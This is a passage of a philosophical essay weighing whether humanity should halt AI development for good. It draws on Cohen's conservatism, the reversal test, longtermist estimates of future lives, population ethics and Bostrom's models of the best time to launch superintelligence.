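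But a safe superintelligence needn't change human beings. If people stay as they are and the machine works for them, Agar's argument doesn't count directly against it. Opposing such a superintelligence requires an argument that also covers institutions and ways of life.

### Cohen on keeping what has value

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something as good or better. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and later saw how to turn the same material into an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David* even though everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better.

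This is different from saying that *David* is the best possible statue, or that the present is the best possible world. Someone who says that will have to give in if *Eve* turns out better, but Cohen grants from the start that *Eve* would be better. He wrote that conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value" (quoted in Bader's 2013 review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*).

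Cohen had three grounds for this bias. Some things have personal value because of their history with someone, as a wedding dress has for the woman who wore it. Others matter as the particular valuable things they are. Like Sandel, Cohen also thought we should accept some things as they come. He applied this to human nature. If geneticists could remove bad traits such as envy, he would not want them to remove them all, because these traits belong to the package that makes humans the creatures we cherish. He added that a further reason to keep human beings as they are is "that they are us".

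A case for a halt in this spirit would say that science, courts and novels are worth keeping as the work of humans, even if a machine could do all of it better. Cohen declined to say how much better a replacement would have to be before we gave way. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him telling readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that may conflict with it.

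On Bader's account of the bias, we should replace one thing with another only if the gain is larger than the extra weight the first thing gets for existing. In the earlier example, settling was worth 100 and a successful superintelligence 1,000. If the danger were removed, a follower of Cohen could refuse superintelligence only by giving the present an extra weight of at least 900, nine times what it is worth. That would be more like a veto than the bias Cohen was defending. If superintelligence made the world only a fifth better, a much weaker bias would be enough to justify refusing it.

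Bader also noticed that the extra weight can shift from one world to another. If the present world is worth 100 and gets an extra 30 for existing, it counts as 130, and people should keep it rather than switch to a possible world worth 120. But if they switch anyway, the new world gets extra weight for existing, so its inhabitants should be glad of a change that their parents had reason to resist. Bader considers this inconsistent, but it may be no worse than the position of parents who wouldn't swap their daughter for any other child, though they know they would have said the same of a different one.

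Cohen's claim applies no more to the world of December 2026 than to the world at any other time. People in 1926 had the same reason to keep their world that we have to keep ours, and people in 2126 will too, even if machines run theirs.

Some philosophers explain Cohen's examples in more ordinary terms. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many of them by counting an object's historical significance as part of its value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, thinks that we become attached to the things that make up our lives and have reason to keep them because losing them hurts. If Quigley is right, the reason may last only as long as the people who are attached. Children born into a world that superintelligence had already changed would feel no such loss. Quigley's view therefore gives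 us a reason to introduce superintelligence slowly, perhaps over a lifetime, but only a weak reason to keep it out for ever.

### The reversal test

Critics suspect that people prefer what they have and find reasons for it afterwards. Psychologists call this status quo bias, and there is good evidence for it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate as a reward, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although the items had been assigned at random.

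In another study, Californian electricity customers were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with that less reliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias in moral arguments. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even with a safe treatment, we can ask them whether it would be good to lower it. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that the present level is about the best, at least compared with the levels just above and below. That would be a striking coincidence, so they owe us an explanation. If they can't give one, we should suspect that they favor the present level only because it is the present level.

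The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, came close to applying this test to the length of life. In *Beyond Therapy*, the Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and wondered whether lives had therefore already become too long. It said that it wouldn't want to shorten them, but also that it didn't consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse needs to explain why.

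The test also applies to AI. Someone who wants to halt it in December 2026 should say whether they would also like to undo the last three years of progress. H.F., who would have been content with the world of about 2010, can say yes and so passes. Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass too, since he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over their children. Anyone who says no has to explain why the right level of AI happens to be the current one.

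A second version, the double reversal test, is for people who do have an explanation, such as the upheaval a change would cause. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and surely we should use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they are today. Hardly anyone would say we should add more poison to stay as we were. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as using the therapy when there was never any poison, so it is hard to maintain that using it then would have been bad. People who refuse to add poison have already taken risk and upheaval into account.

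A similar case for AI might begin with an ageing population that leaves the world short of scientists. Governments approve a more capable AI to keep medical research at its present pace. Decades later the number of scientists recovers, and research is about to speed up. Most people would not switch off the AI to keep research at its old pace, so they should also approve of a more capable AI today, if it is as safe. This argument supports only a modest improvement in AI, since making up for a shortage of scientists would not require superintelligence.

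Bostrom and Ord answer this by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery. By the end, people are far more intelligent than today, and it is hard to name the point at which anyone should have refused. Cohen considered a similar series and drew the opposite conclusion. In his example, a man replaces defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones until a lot of him is artificial. Cohen called this "ghastly", though each replacement sounds sensible. People who share his reaction won't agree that a series of changes is good just because each step is.

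### Can defenders of the present pass the test?

One answer to the test is that the change itself would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord accept this answer in some cases, such as making everyone four inches taller, which would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles with no obvious benefit. Superintelligence could cause far more disruption, since whole professions might lose their work. But a society would go through the disruption once and later generations would keep the benefits, so the disruption would have to be enormous to justify a permanent halt. If it might be that bad, for example because it could end in war, the argument is again about danger.

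Another answer is that superintelligence is too large a change for the test. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive about very large changes. It would be a strange coincidence if the best level of intelligence lay within a point or two of ours, but not if it lay somewhere between ours and a god's. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think. This is a good answer, but it supports stopping some way above today's AI rather than at today's level.

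The test also assumes that the quantity in question could rise or fall. If that quantity is the share of important decisions that humans make, it can hardly rise, because it is already close to the maximum. So it would be no coincidence if the present level were the best. We happily hand some decisions to machines, but we can keep the important ones. Passengers on a plane flown by autopilot, for example, still choose where to fly.

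Cohen's claim offers another way to defend a preference for the present. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that if existing ways of life have value worth preserving, a change in either direction may destroy some of it. The present level can then be better than the alternatives even if it is not the best in any other way. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because other reasons may outweigh the reason to preserve existing value.

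*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle merely restates status quo bias as a theory. If people irrationally prefer what exists, they would find the principle attractive whether or not it was true. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends the bias against Bostrom and Ord, arguing that such inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That argument may hold for a preference for familiar food, but it is weaker for decisions about superintelligence, which our ancestors never faced.

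The objection weakens Cohen's principle without refuting it. We are also biased towards our own children, and an evolutionary explanation of that bias doesn't show that a father should exchange his son for a cleverer boy. Nebel recalls the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children. God later gives Job ten more, but he has still lost the first ones.

*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) considers whether it is permissible to favor humanity as we favor our families. Perhaps it is, but such partiality has limits. A mother may save her own son first, but she may not stop a hospital from treating other people's children. Attachment to human life as it is therefore justifies choosing to live without advanced AI more easily than it justifies imposing a halt on everyone.

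Defenders of the present can also distinguish improving something from replacing it. Cohen wanted All Souls, an Oxford college, to keep its character, but not to stay exactly the same. *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* observes that plumbing and electricity improved the college without spoiling its character, while a glass tower in the main quad would spoil it, even if built slowly. Similarly, a wife may save her marriage by helping her husband overcome his envy, but would end it by leaving him for a more cheerful man. Cohen's principle therefore counts in favor of life extension, which preserves something valuable that ageing destroys.

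AI can be either kind of change. A program that helps a doctor read scans is like the plumbing. A superintelligence that takes over medicine, research and government would leave people alive and healthy but replace them in most of what they do. This is the best argument from attachment for stopping short of superintelligence, but it doesn't count against AI that remains a tool.

In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher uses Cohen's principle to argue for changing people. He suggests that biomedical enhancement may be essential to maintain our present values. As machines improve, people might have to improve too to keep their place. A halt to AI would remove that pressure and let people stay as they are, so it looks like the more conservative choice.

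### Would life still have a point?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom also explores at length what people might miss if superintelligence goes well and machines can do everything better than people. He considers losing paid work the smaller problem, since people could turn to hobbies, sport and their children. But many of these activities also serve purposes that technology could serve without us. If a pill kept you fit, you would no longer need to exercise, and a robot might look after your toddler more patiently than you do.

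Bostrom argues that much would be left. Pleasure and the experience of beauty need no further purpose. People could do things for their own sake or set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. They could also take part in traditions and relationships where it matters who does something, such as when a grandmother wants a visit from her grandson rather than a robot.

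The golf example comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in utopia would spend their lives playing games. Suits was less sure that games would satisfy them. At the end of the book, his hero has a vision of people who decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than computer-made ones, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again.

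In *Enough*, McKibben similarly fears that genetic engineering would take the meaning out of efforts like the marathon he describes running, because runners could no longer tell how much of the achievement was theirs. But the marathon meant something to him even though nobody needed him to run it and he could have covered the 26 miles by car. Chess is also still hugely popular, although computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s.

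Science is harder to rescue than chess, because players can start a new game but a theorem can be discovered for the first time only once. A mathematician who has spent twenty years on a problem that an AI then solves overnight can still enjoy the proof, but has lost the chance to find it first. Superintelligence might use up most such chances within a few years, and people couldn't get them back by agreeing to new rules. But a patient waiting for a cure doesn't mind who discovers it, and would be appalled if we left the disease alone so that a human scientist could have the satisfaction of finding the cure.

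## Would stopping for good be as bad as extinction?

Some longtermists think it would be nearly as bad as extinction if people halted AI for good and lived contentedly on Earth for as long as the species lasted. Longtermists hold that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that our choices now affect whether they ever live. If they are right, humanity could lose almost all its potential without anyone in the halted world feeling the loss.

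### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. In the third, "flawed realization", humanity reaches technological maturity but in a dismal way that can't be fixed, for instance if machines that feel nothing replace people. In the fourth, "subsequent ruination", humanity reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them.

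Permanent stagnation can mean a collapse with no recovery, or a plateau, where progress levels off and life goes on. A permanent halt could produce a plateau, and nobody living then would have to be unhappy.

In his earlier paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom compares such outcomes to the worst things that can happen to one person. He counts severe brain damage and life imprisonment alongside death, because they drastically reduce someone's chance of living the life they aspire to. The prison comparison doesn't quite fit a halt that people choose, since we don't pity a monk who spends his life inside a monastery if he wants nothing outside it. But a monk takes vows only for himself, and a permanent halt would bind people who might have wanted something else.

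In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes dystopias that nobody can escape. He thinks people might want to live in some of these dystopias, and one of his examples is a world that gives up technological progress for good, which he expects some natural disaster to destroy eventually. He also writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy".

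Defenders of a halt have one reply under Ord's definition, which is that leaving a potential unused doesn't destroy it. Someone who owns a piano and never plays it can still learn. If every generation could lift the halt but chose to renew it, humanity would keep its potential to the end. That won't satisfy a longtermist who cares about what actually happens, because the extra people never live, whether the potential is destroyed or left unused.

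### Why delay is cheap and "never" is not

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of potential lives lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If ten billion people could live around each star, every century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer per second. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

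Bostrom argues that total utilitarians, who add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. He concludes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

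We can check this with simple numbers. Suppose a civilization among the stars would last a billion years and be equally good in each of them, and that humanity has a 90% chance of getting there if it builds superintelligence now. The expected future is then 900 million good years. If people wait 10 million years and the chance rises to 91%, the expected future is 91% of 990 million, or about 901 million, so the wait is just worth it. Longer and shorter delays work the same way:

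| Delay | Share of the future lost | Rise in the chance of success that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 100 million | About a millionth of a percentage point |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | About a thousandth of a percentage point |
| 10 million years | 1% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 100 million years | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| For ever | Everything beyond Earth | No rise is enough |

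A finite delay can make a later civilization more likely, but a permanent halt prevents it from ever existing. Someone who reasons like Bostrom could therefore support a ten-thousand-year pause to make AI slightly safer and still oppose a permanent halt that removed the danger completely. They would even prefer building AI with a 99% chance of extinction to never building it, since a 1% chance of a civilization lasting a billion years across many galaxies still gives an expected 10 million years.

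The phrase "astronomical waste" has shifted in meaning since 2003. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers now usually use it to mean the loss if humanity never spreads into space, or spreads badly, rather than the loss from delay. The newer meaning is the one that counts against a permanent halt.

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists four assumptions behind Bostrom's result: that two galaxies are worth twice as much as one, that replacing everyone alive with different people would be no great loss, that waiting doesn't make the eventual civilization any worse, and that a life counts the same whenever it takes place. Barnett finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling. He especially doubts the third, because values could drift a long way over a million years, and people who worry about giving AI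 the wrong values should worry about that too. If he is right, long delays lose more value than the table shows. But that doesn't make a permanent halt look any better, so its defenders have to dispute one of the other assumptions.

### How many lives a halt would forgo

A halted future could still be very large. Bostrom (2013) supposes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes 11 billion lives per century for a million years, roughly how long a mammal species lasts, and gets about 10¹⁴. That is about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived.

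Newberry also estimates how many lives there could be if humanity spread into space, or if some of our successors were minds running on computers:

| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every galaxy within reach | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

If a halt keeps humanity on Earth with 10¹⁴ lives, that is one part in 10²² of the lives the Milky Way alone might hold, a far smaller share than one grain is of all the sand on Earth's beaches.

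Newberry's best guess, allowing for the chance that people never leave Earth, is 10³⁰ lives. Newberry also gives an estimate of 10²⁸ expected lives for a sceptic who thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the Solar System and no chance of going further. Multiplying the listed inputs gives closer to 10²³, but that is still a billion times the 10¹⁴ lives on Earth. Even if these estimates were a million times too high, they would still exceed the number of lives on Earth.

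Some longtermists conclude that stagnation is about as bad as extinction. In one version of the argument, humanity turns down advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people do now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano kills everyone. If humanity achieves a billionth of its potential in that time, it has lost the other 99.9999999%, and it would have lost only slightly more by going extinct this century.

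The arithmetic is right, but "about as bad" is misleading. A rescuer who can save one passenger from a sinking ship, but not the other thousand, still thinks it matters whether she saves that one. Likewise, someone choosing between certain extinction and a permanent halt would have trillions of reasons to choose the halt. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that measuring futures as fractions of the best one can make good worlds sound barren. Our own world with all the suffering removed might also score only a tiny fraction.

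### A technosceptic because of longtermism

When a commenter on the 2024 forum post brought up Newberry's estimates, H.F. replied, "I'm a technoskeptic because I'm a longtermist," meaning that AI might stop all those people from living. The commenter pointed out that only the four smallest estimates, for biological people on Earth, would apply if humans went on living as they did in 2010. H.F. answered that those numbers were still vast.

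H.F. is right that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. But a 10% risk to the 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth is an expected loss of 10¹³, and a 90% chance of settling the Milky Way would add far more expected lives than that. Anyone who argues from the number of future people has to count those who would live beyond Earth too, unless there is a reason to exclude them.

H.F. gave two reasons for stopping there. One was that digital minds aren't people. But even without digital minds, there could be 10⁴⁵ biological people if humanity reached every available galaxy. H.F. would also have to give less weight to biological people on other planets, and it's hard to see why someone born on Mars should matter less than someone born on Earth.

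A reader who is unsure about digital minds can't ignore them either. If each digital life counted a billionth as much as a biological one, the 10⁵⁴ in the last row of the table would still be worth 10⁴⁵ biological lives. The total would fall to nothing only if we were nearly certain that computers can't have experiences.

H.F.'s other reason was that what matters is how good lives are, not how many there are. Many people would agree. But if that's right, the vast number of people who could live on Earth doesn't help H.F.'s case for technoscepticism either. Longtermism supports being very cautious about AI now, and it could support a pause longer than recorded history, but it doesn't support a permanent halt without some further view about which lives count.

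### Do people who never exist lose anything?

The longtermist argument depends on the impersonal view, on which it is a loss if a good life never begins. On a person-affecting view, leaving the galaxies empty harms nobody. Bostrom considers how bad extinction would be for a person-affecting utilitarian who expects nobody now alive to live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would cut about 40 years from each living person's life, a loss he puts in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. A halt takes none of those years away, so for this utilitarian it is nowhere near as bad as extinction. It could still be bad for people who would have lived much longer with AI's help, and Bostrom thinks the chance of such longer lives should lead a person-affecting utilitarian to favor faster progress.

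Person-affecting views usually count the interests of people who will exist whichever choice we make, and the forum commenter suggested that there might be a great many of them. Bostrom explains in a footnote that there would be very few, because a big decision changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different children are born. A few generations after a halt, almost everyone alive would be someone who wouldn't have been born without it, so they couldn't complain that the halt had made them worse off.

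According to average views, a world is as good as the average life in it, so a world with 10⁴⁵ people is no better than one with 10¹⁴ if they live equally well. Suppose the average life is worth 10 for the hundred billion people who have lived so far, 50 in a halted world, and 100 after a successful superintelligence. Extinction soon would leave the average over all of history at about 10. A long halted future would raise it to almost 50, and a long future with superintelligence to almost 100.

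With these numbers, a halt is closer to the best outcome than many longtermists think, but it isn't the best choice. Someone who maximizes the average would build superintelligence if it had more than a 44% chance of going well. Average views also have a well-known flaw. They imply that if everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

Critical-level views add the amount by which each life's well-being exceeds some positive level, and subtract any shortfall. This gives "good enough" an exact meaning, but makes it dangerous to get the level wrong. If each life after a permanent halt is worth 50, it improves the world when the critical level is 40. At a level of 60, each of those lives makes the world worse, so the halt is worse than extinction even though everyone living after it is glad to be alive.

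People who discount the future consider both outcomes less bad. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today, so settlers living millions of years from now hardly count. The main loss from a halt is then what AI would have added over the next century or two, and the main loss from extinction is the lives people would have had in the same period. Bostrom thinks some discounting wouldn't change his result, but a steady 1% would. Most philosophers reject discounting people's well-being simply because they live later, since a person in pain in 3026 will suffer as much as a person in pain today.

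### Is a world twice as large twice as good?

Someone can hold the impersonal view and still think that value has a ceiling, so that the billionth happy planet adds less than the first. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) test this idea with a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live there at any time. They are wonderfully happy, at peace, and free to live almost as they like, and animals suffer very little. Becoming this good would be a great achievement for a halted civilization.

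They measure the value of such a world by asking what gamble someone would accept in its place. Extinction counts as 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach counts as 1. If you would trade common-sense utopia for a coin toss between that best future and extinction, you value it at less than 0.5.

If value is linear, meaning that using twice the resources equally well is twice as good, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future. Even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would be worth about one 20-billionth as much, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who accepts this view should prefer a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. By Newberry's numbers, they should give up a safe 10¹⁴ lives on Earth for a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of reaching every galaxy.

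Hardly anyone would take that bet, and many people think it discredits the argument. But giving up linear value creates problems too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory has at least one of three problems: it requires giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a huge one, it permits turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it ranks A above B and B above C but not A above C.

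The case against a permanent halt can rest on ordinary probabilities, though. Most experts who give figures think superintelligence is more likely to leave humanity alive than to kill everyone. If a good outcome had even a one in ten chance of leading to humanity settling other star systems, that would be the kind of probability people act on every day. We can refuse to bet everything on a 1 in 10³⁰ chance and still think that halting for ever gives up too much.

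A ceiling on value would help defenders of a halt more, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it can be low enough. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, then humans can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value still rises roughly in proportion to what we add. For one good planet to be nearly as good as possible, the ceiling has to apply to what humanity adds. This has the odd result that a new happy planet would be worth little if humans had already made a billion like it, but a great deal if aliens had made them.

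The answer also depends on how we count bad things. Suppose we add up the good and the bad separately, each up to a ceiling, and common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling for good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilization spread across every reachable galaxy would then lose more than half its value if it contained one star system's worth of misery. They conclude that a nearly perfect future is hard to reach. The same point also gives people who count this way a reason to stay small, since a civilization spread across billions of galaxies will almost certainly have a miserable star system somewhere, while a single well-run planet might not.

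If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a halted world can score well too. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies just good enough to offset them, and one happy planet would count as mostly great, which is hard to believe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare two policies. The safe one gives a 5% chance of a nearly ideal future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of a nearly ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible one. We can score both with the values they suggest elsewhere in the essay, treating the nearly ideal future as the best possible and the terrible one as the worst possible.

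| How value works | Safe policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling and no floor | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.77 | −999 |

A permanent halt is like the safe policy without its 5% chance of a nearly ideal future, but only if the halted world can become as good as common-sense utopia. The bottom row shows the best argument here for a halt. If suffering has no limit but happiness does, even a modest chance of a vast and terrible future is worse than settling for one good planet. But someone who thinks this way may also prefer extinction to any future with a risk of disaster, as H.F. nearly did.

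People who aren't sure which row is right have no agreed way to combine the rows. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several methods. One strongly favors the safe policy, another slightly favors it, and a third strongly favors the ambitious policy.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the essay for giving too little weight to terrible futures in one of its models. The model multiplies several scores between 0 and 1 to get the value of the future, so that value can be close to zero but never negative. This matters a great deal for a halt, because staying on Earth limits how much can go wrong as well as how much can go well. A future with trillions of digital workers whom people own and mistreat would be far larger than ours and might be much worse.

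Even without horrors, continuing to superintelligence might not get us close to the best future. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, though he has since changed his view. That estimate wouldn't justify a permanent halt to anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of lives, because 1% of 10⁴⁵ lives is still far more than Earth could hold.

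### Could humanity reach the stars without more AI?

Under a permanent halt, people could still build rockets and telescopes, and could use the AI of 2026 to help them. The comparison so far has assumed that a halt would keep them on Earth, as in the world H.F. stipulated. Bostrom's definition doesn't separate the two cases. Technological maturity presumably includes superintelligence, so humanity would count as permanently stagnant after a halt even if it settled the whole galaxy.

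Newberry thinks a minimal settlement of the Solar System is already technically possible. The Voyager probes, launched in the 1970s, have left the Solar System, and spacecraft with nuclear propulsion could go far faster. Physicists have also worked out ways to send material to other galaxies using known physics. But none of this shows that humans could keep people alive on the journey or govern thousands of worlds without advanced AI, which some longtermists think would be practically impossible.

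A permanent halt would be as bad as extinction only if it made settling space nearly impossible, not just very slow. If AI could take us to other stars in a century and human scientists would need 100,000 years, the slower route would lose only about one ten-thousandth of a billion-year future. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of getting humanity to the stars and otherwise kills everyone. If a halted humanity had a 50% chance of getting there eventually, stopping would forgo less than half of the expected future. If its chance were above 90%, a longtermist should want the halt.

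That chance depends partly on whether a halted civilization would last long enough, and partly on whether its colonies would keep the halt. A radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so nobody on Earth could stop a colony there from starting to build superintelligence. People who wanted both to settle other stars and to halt AI progress permanently would have to trust every colony to keep the halt for as long as that colony lasted.

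## What would people alive today lose?

One objection to a permanent halt is that it would hurt people alive today, including people we know. All of us are going to die, most within a few decades, and superintelligence might be able to prevent that. Someone can make this objection without giving any weight to people who might one day live in other star systems.

Nick Bostrom develops the objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper surprised readers who remembered his case for long delays in *Astronomical Waste*. He hasn't retracted that case, but he now asks what would be best for people who already exist, and his answer favors much less delay.

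### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. A bypass might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. He could sensibly accept a large risk, or wait a little if a more skilful surgeon is on the way.

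The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year and some 620 million during a ten-year pause. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Comparing AI development to heart surgery works only if we count just the people now alive. Each of us will soon die, like a heart patient who refuses surgery, but new people are born to replace those who die, and the human population has never been larger. And if developing AI kills us, it also kills our children and grandchildren, whereas failed surgery kills only the patient.

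Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only people alive today, and leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he says he may never write. He also sticks to what he calls mundane considerations, the kind that most educated people wouldn't find outlandish. He therefore leaves out aliens, digital minds with moral status and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. He thinks these matter but would obscure some simpler points.

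### How much risk would a longer life be worth?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins by comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

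Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

A launch raises the life expectancy of people alive today whenever x, its chance of killing everyone, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even with a 95% chance of killing everyone, a launch would give them an average of 70 more years (5% of 1,400), compared with the 40 they have now.

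Bostrom told a reader that he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but the case for going ahead doesn't depend on people living for centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is still more than three times the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey.

The general formula also allows for how good life is. Call the yearly risk of dying m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and call the quality of life q₀ before and q₁ after. At a constant risk m, people live for another 1/m years on average. Launching is therefore better if

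x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence adds 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 33%. If it also makes life twice as good, the figure rises to 67%. If it makes life twice as good but no longer, the figure is 50%, and if it does neither, the figure is zero. The good-enough argument fully applies to someone who wants neither a longer life nor a better one, because that person has no reason to take any risk.

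An average doesn't show who gets the extra years. One commenter suggested that only billionaires might get them. If one person in a hundred received the treatment and the rest lived as they do now, people would have about 54 years left on average after a successful launch. The highest acceptable risk would then be about 25%, even though 99 people in every hundred would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

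### How long would it be worth waiting?

Hardly anyone who takes the danger seriously wants to launch superintelligence this afternoon. In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while researchers make it safer. The catastrophe risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile, people go on dying at the rate m₀. If the launch comes after t years, the average person alive today can expect this many more years of life:

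E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is where waiting slightly longer would no longer raise the total:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

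Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% of its current level each year. Then r is about 0.105, m₀ is 1/40 or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400 or about 0.0007. The expression in brackets comes to about 2.68, its natural logarithm is 0.99, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. Launching today would give people an expected 700 more years of life, and waiting would raise that to about 910.

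One can read the formula as a rule to launch as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the starting risk. At that point, another year of waiting would lose as much life through ordinary deaths as it would save by making the launch safer. If researchers could halve the risk every year, it would be worth waiting until it fell to about 3%. If they could cut it by only 10% a year, then under this rule people should launch once the chance of killing everyone fell to 19%.

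That 19% is too high even if we accept Bostrom's values, because he gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it has far too many people dying early. In a world of roughly 8.2 billion, it implies about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times his own figure of 170,000. The real death rate is about 0.75% a year, and among people now alive it will rise to around 1% over the next two decades as they age. With a rate of 1%, the best wait is about 17 years and the risk at launch is about 8%. The simplification makes short waits look much deadlier than they are, but it doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the averages.

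Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a discount of 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as this year. The second is an assumption that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today. The third is diminishing returns, so ten more years mean more to someone who has 30 left than to someone who has 1,390. Most people seem to value extra years this way, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

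The table gives the best waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the initial risk is 50%. Each row keeps the refinements of the rows above it.

| What counts | Risk never falls | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discount of 3% a year | Never launch | 29 years | 11 years | 3.9 years |
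| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
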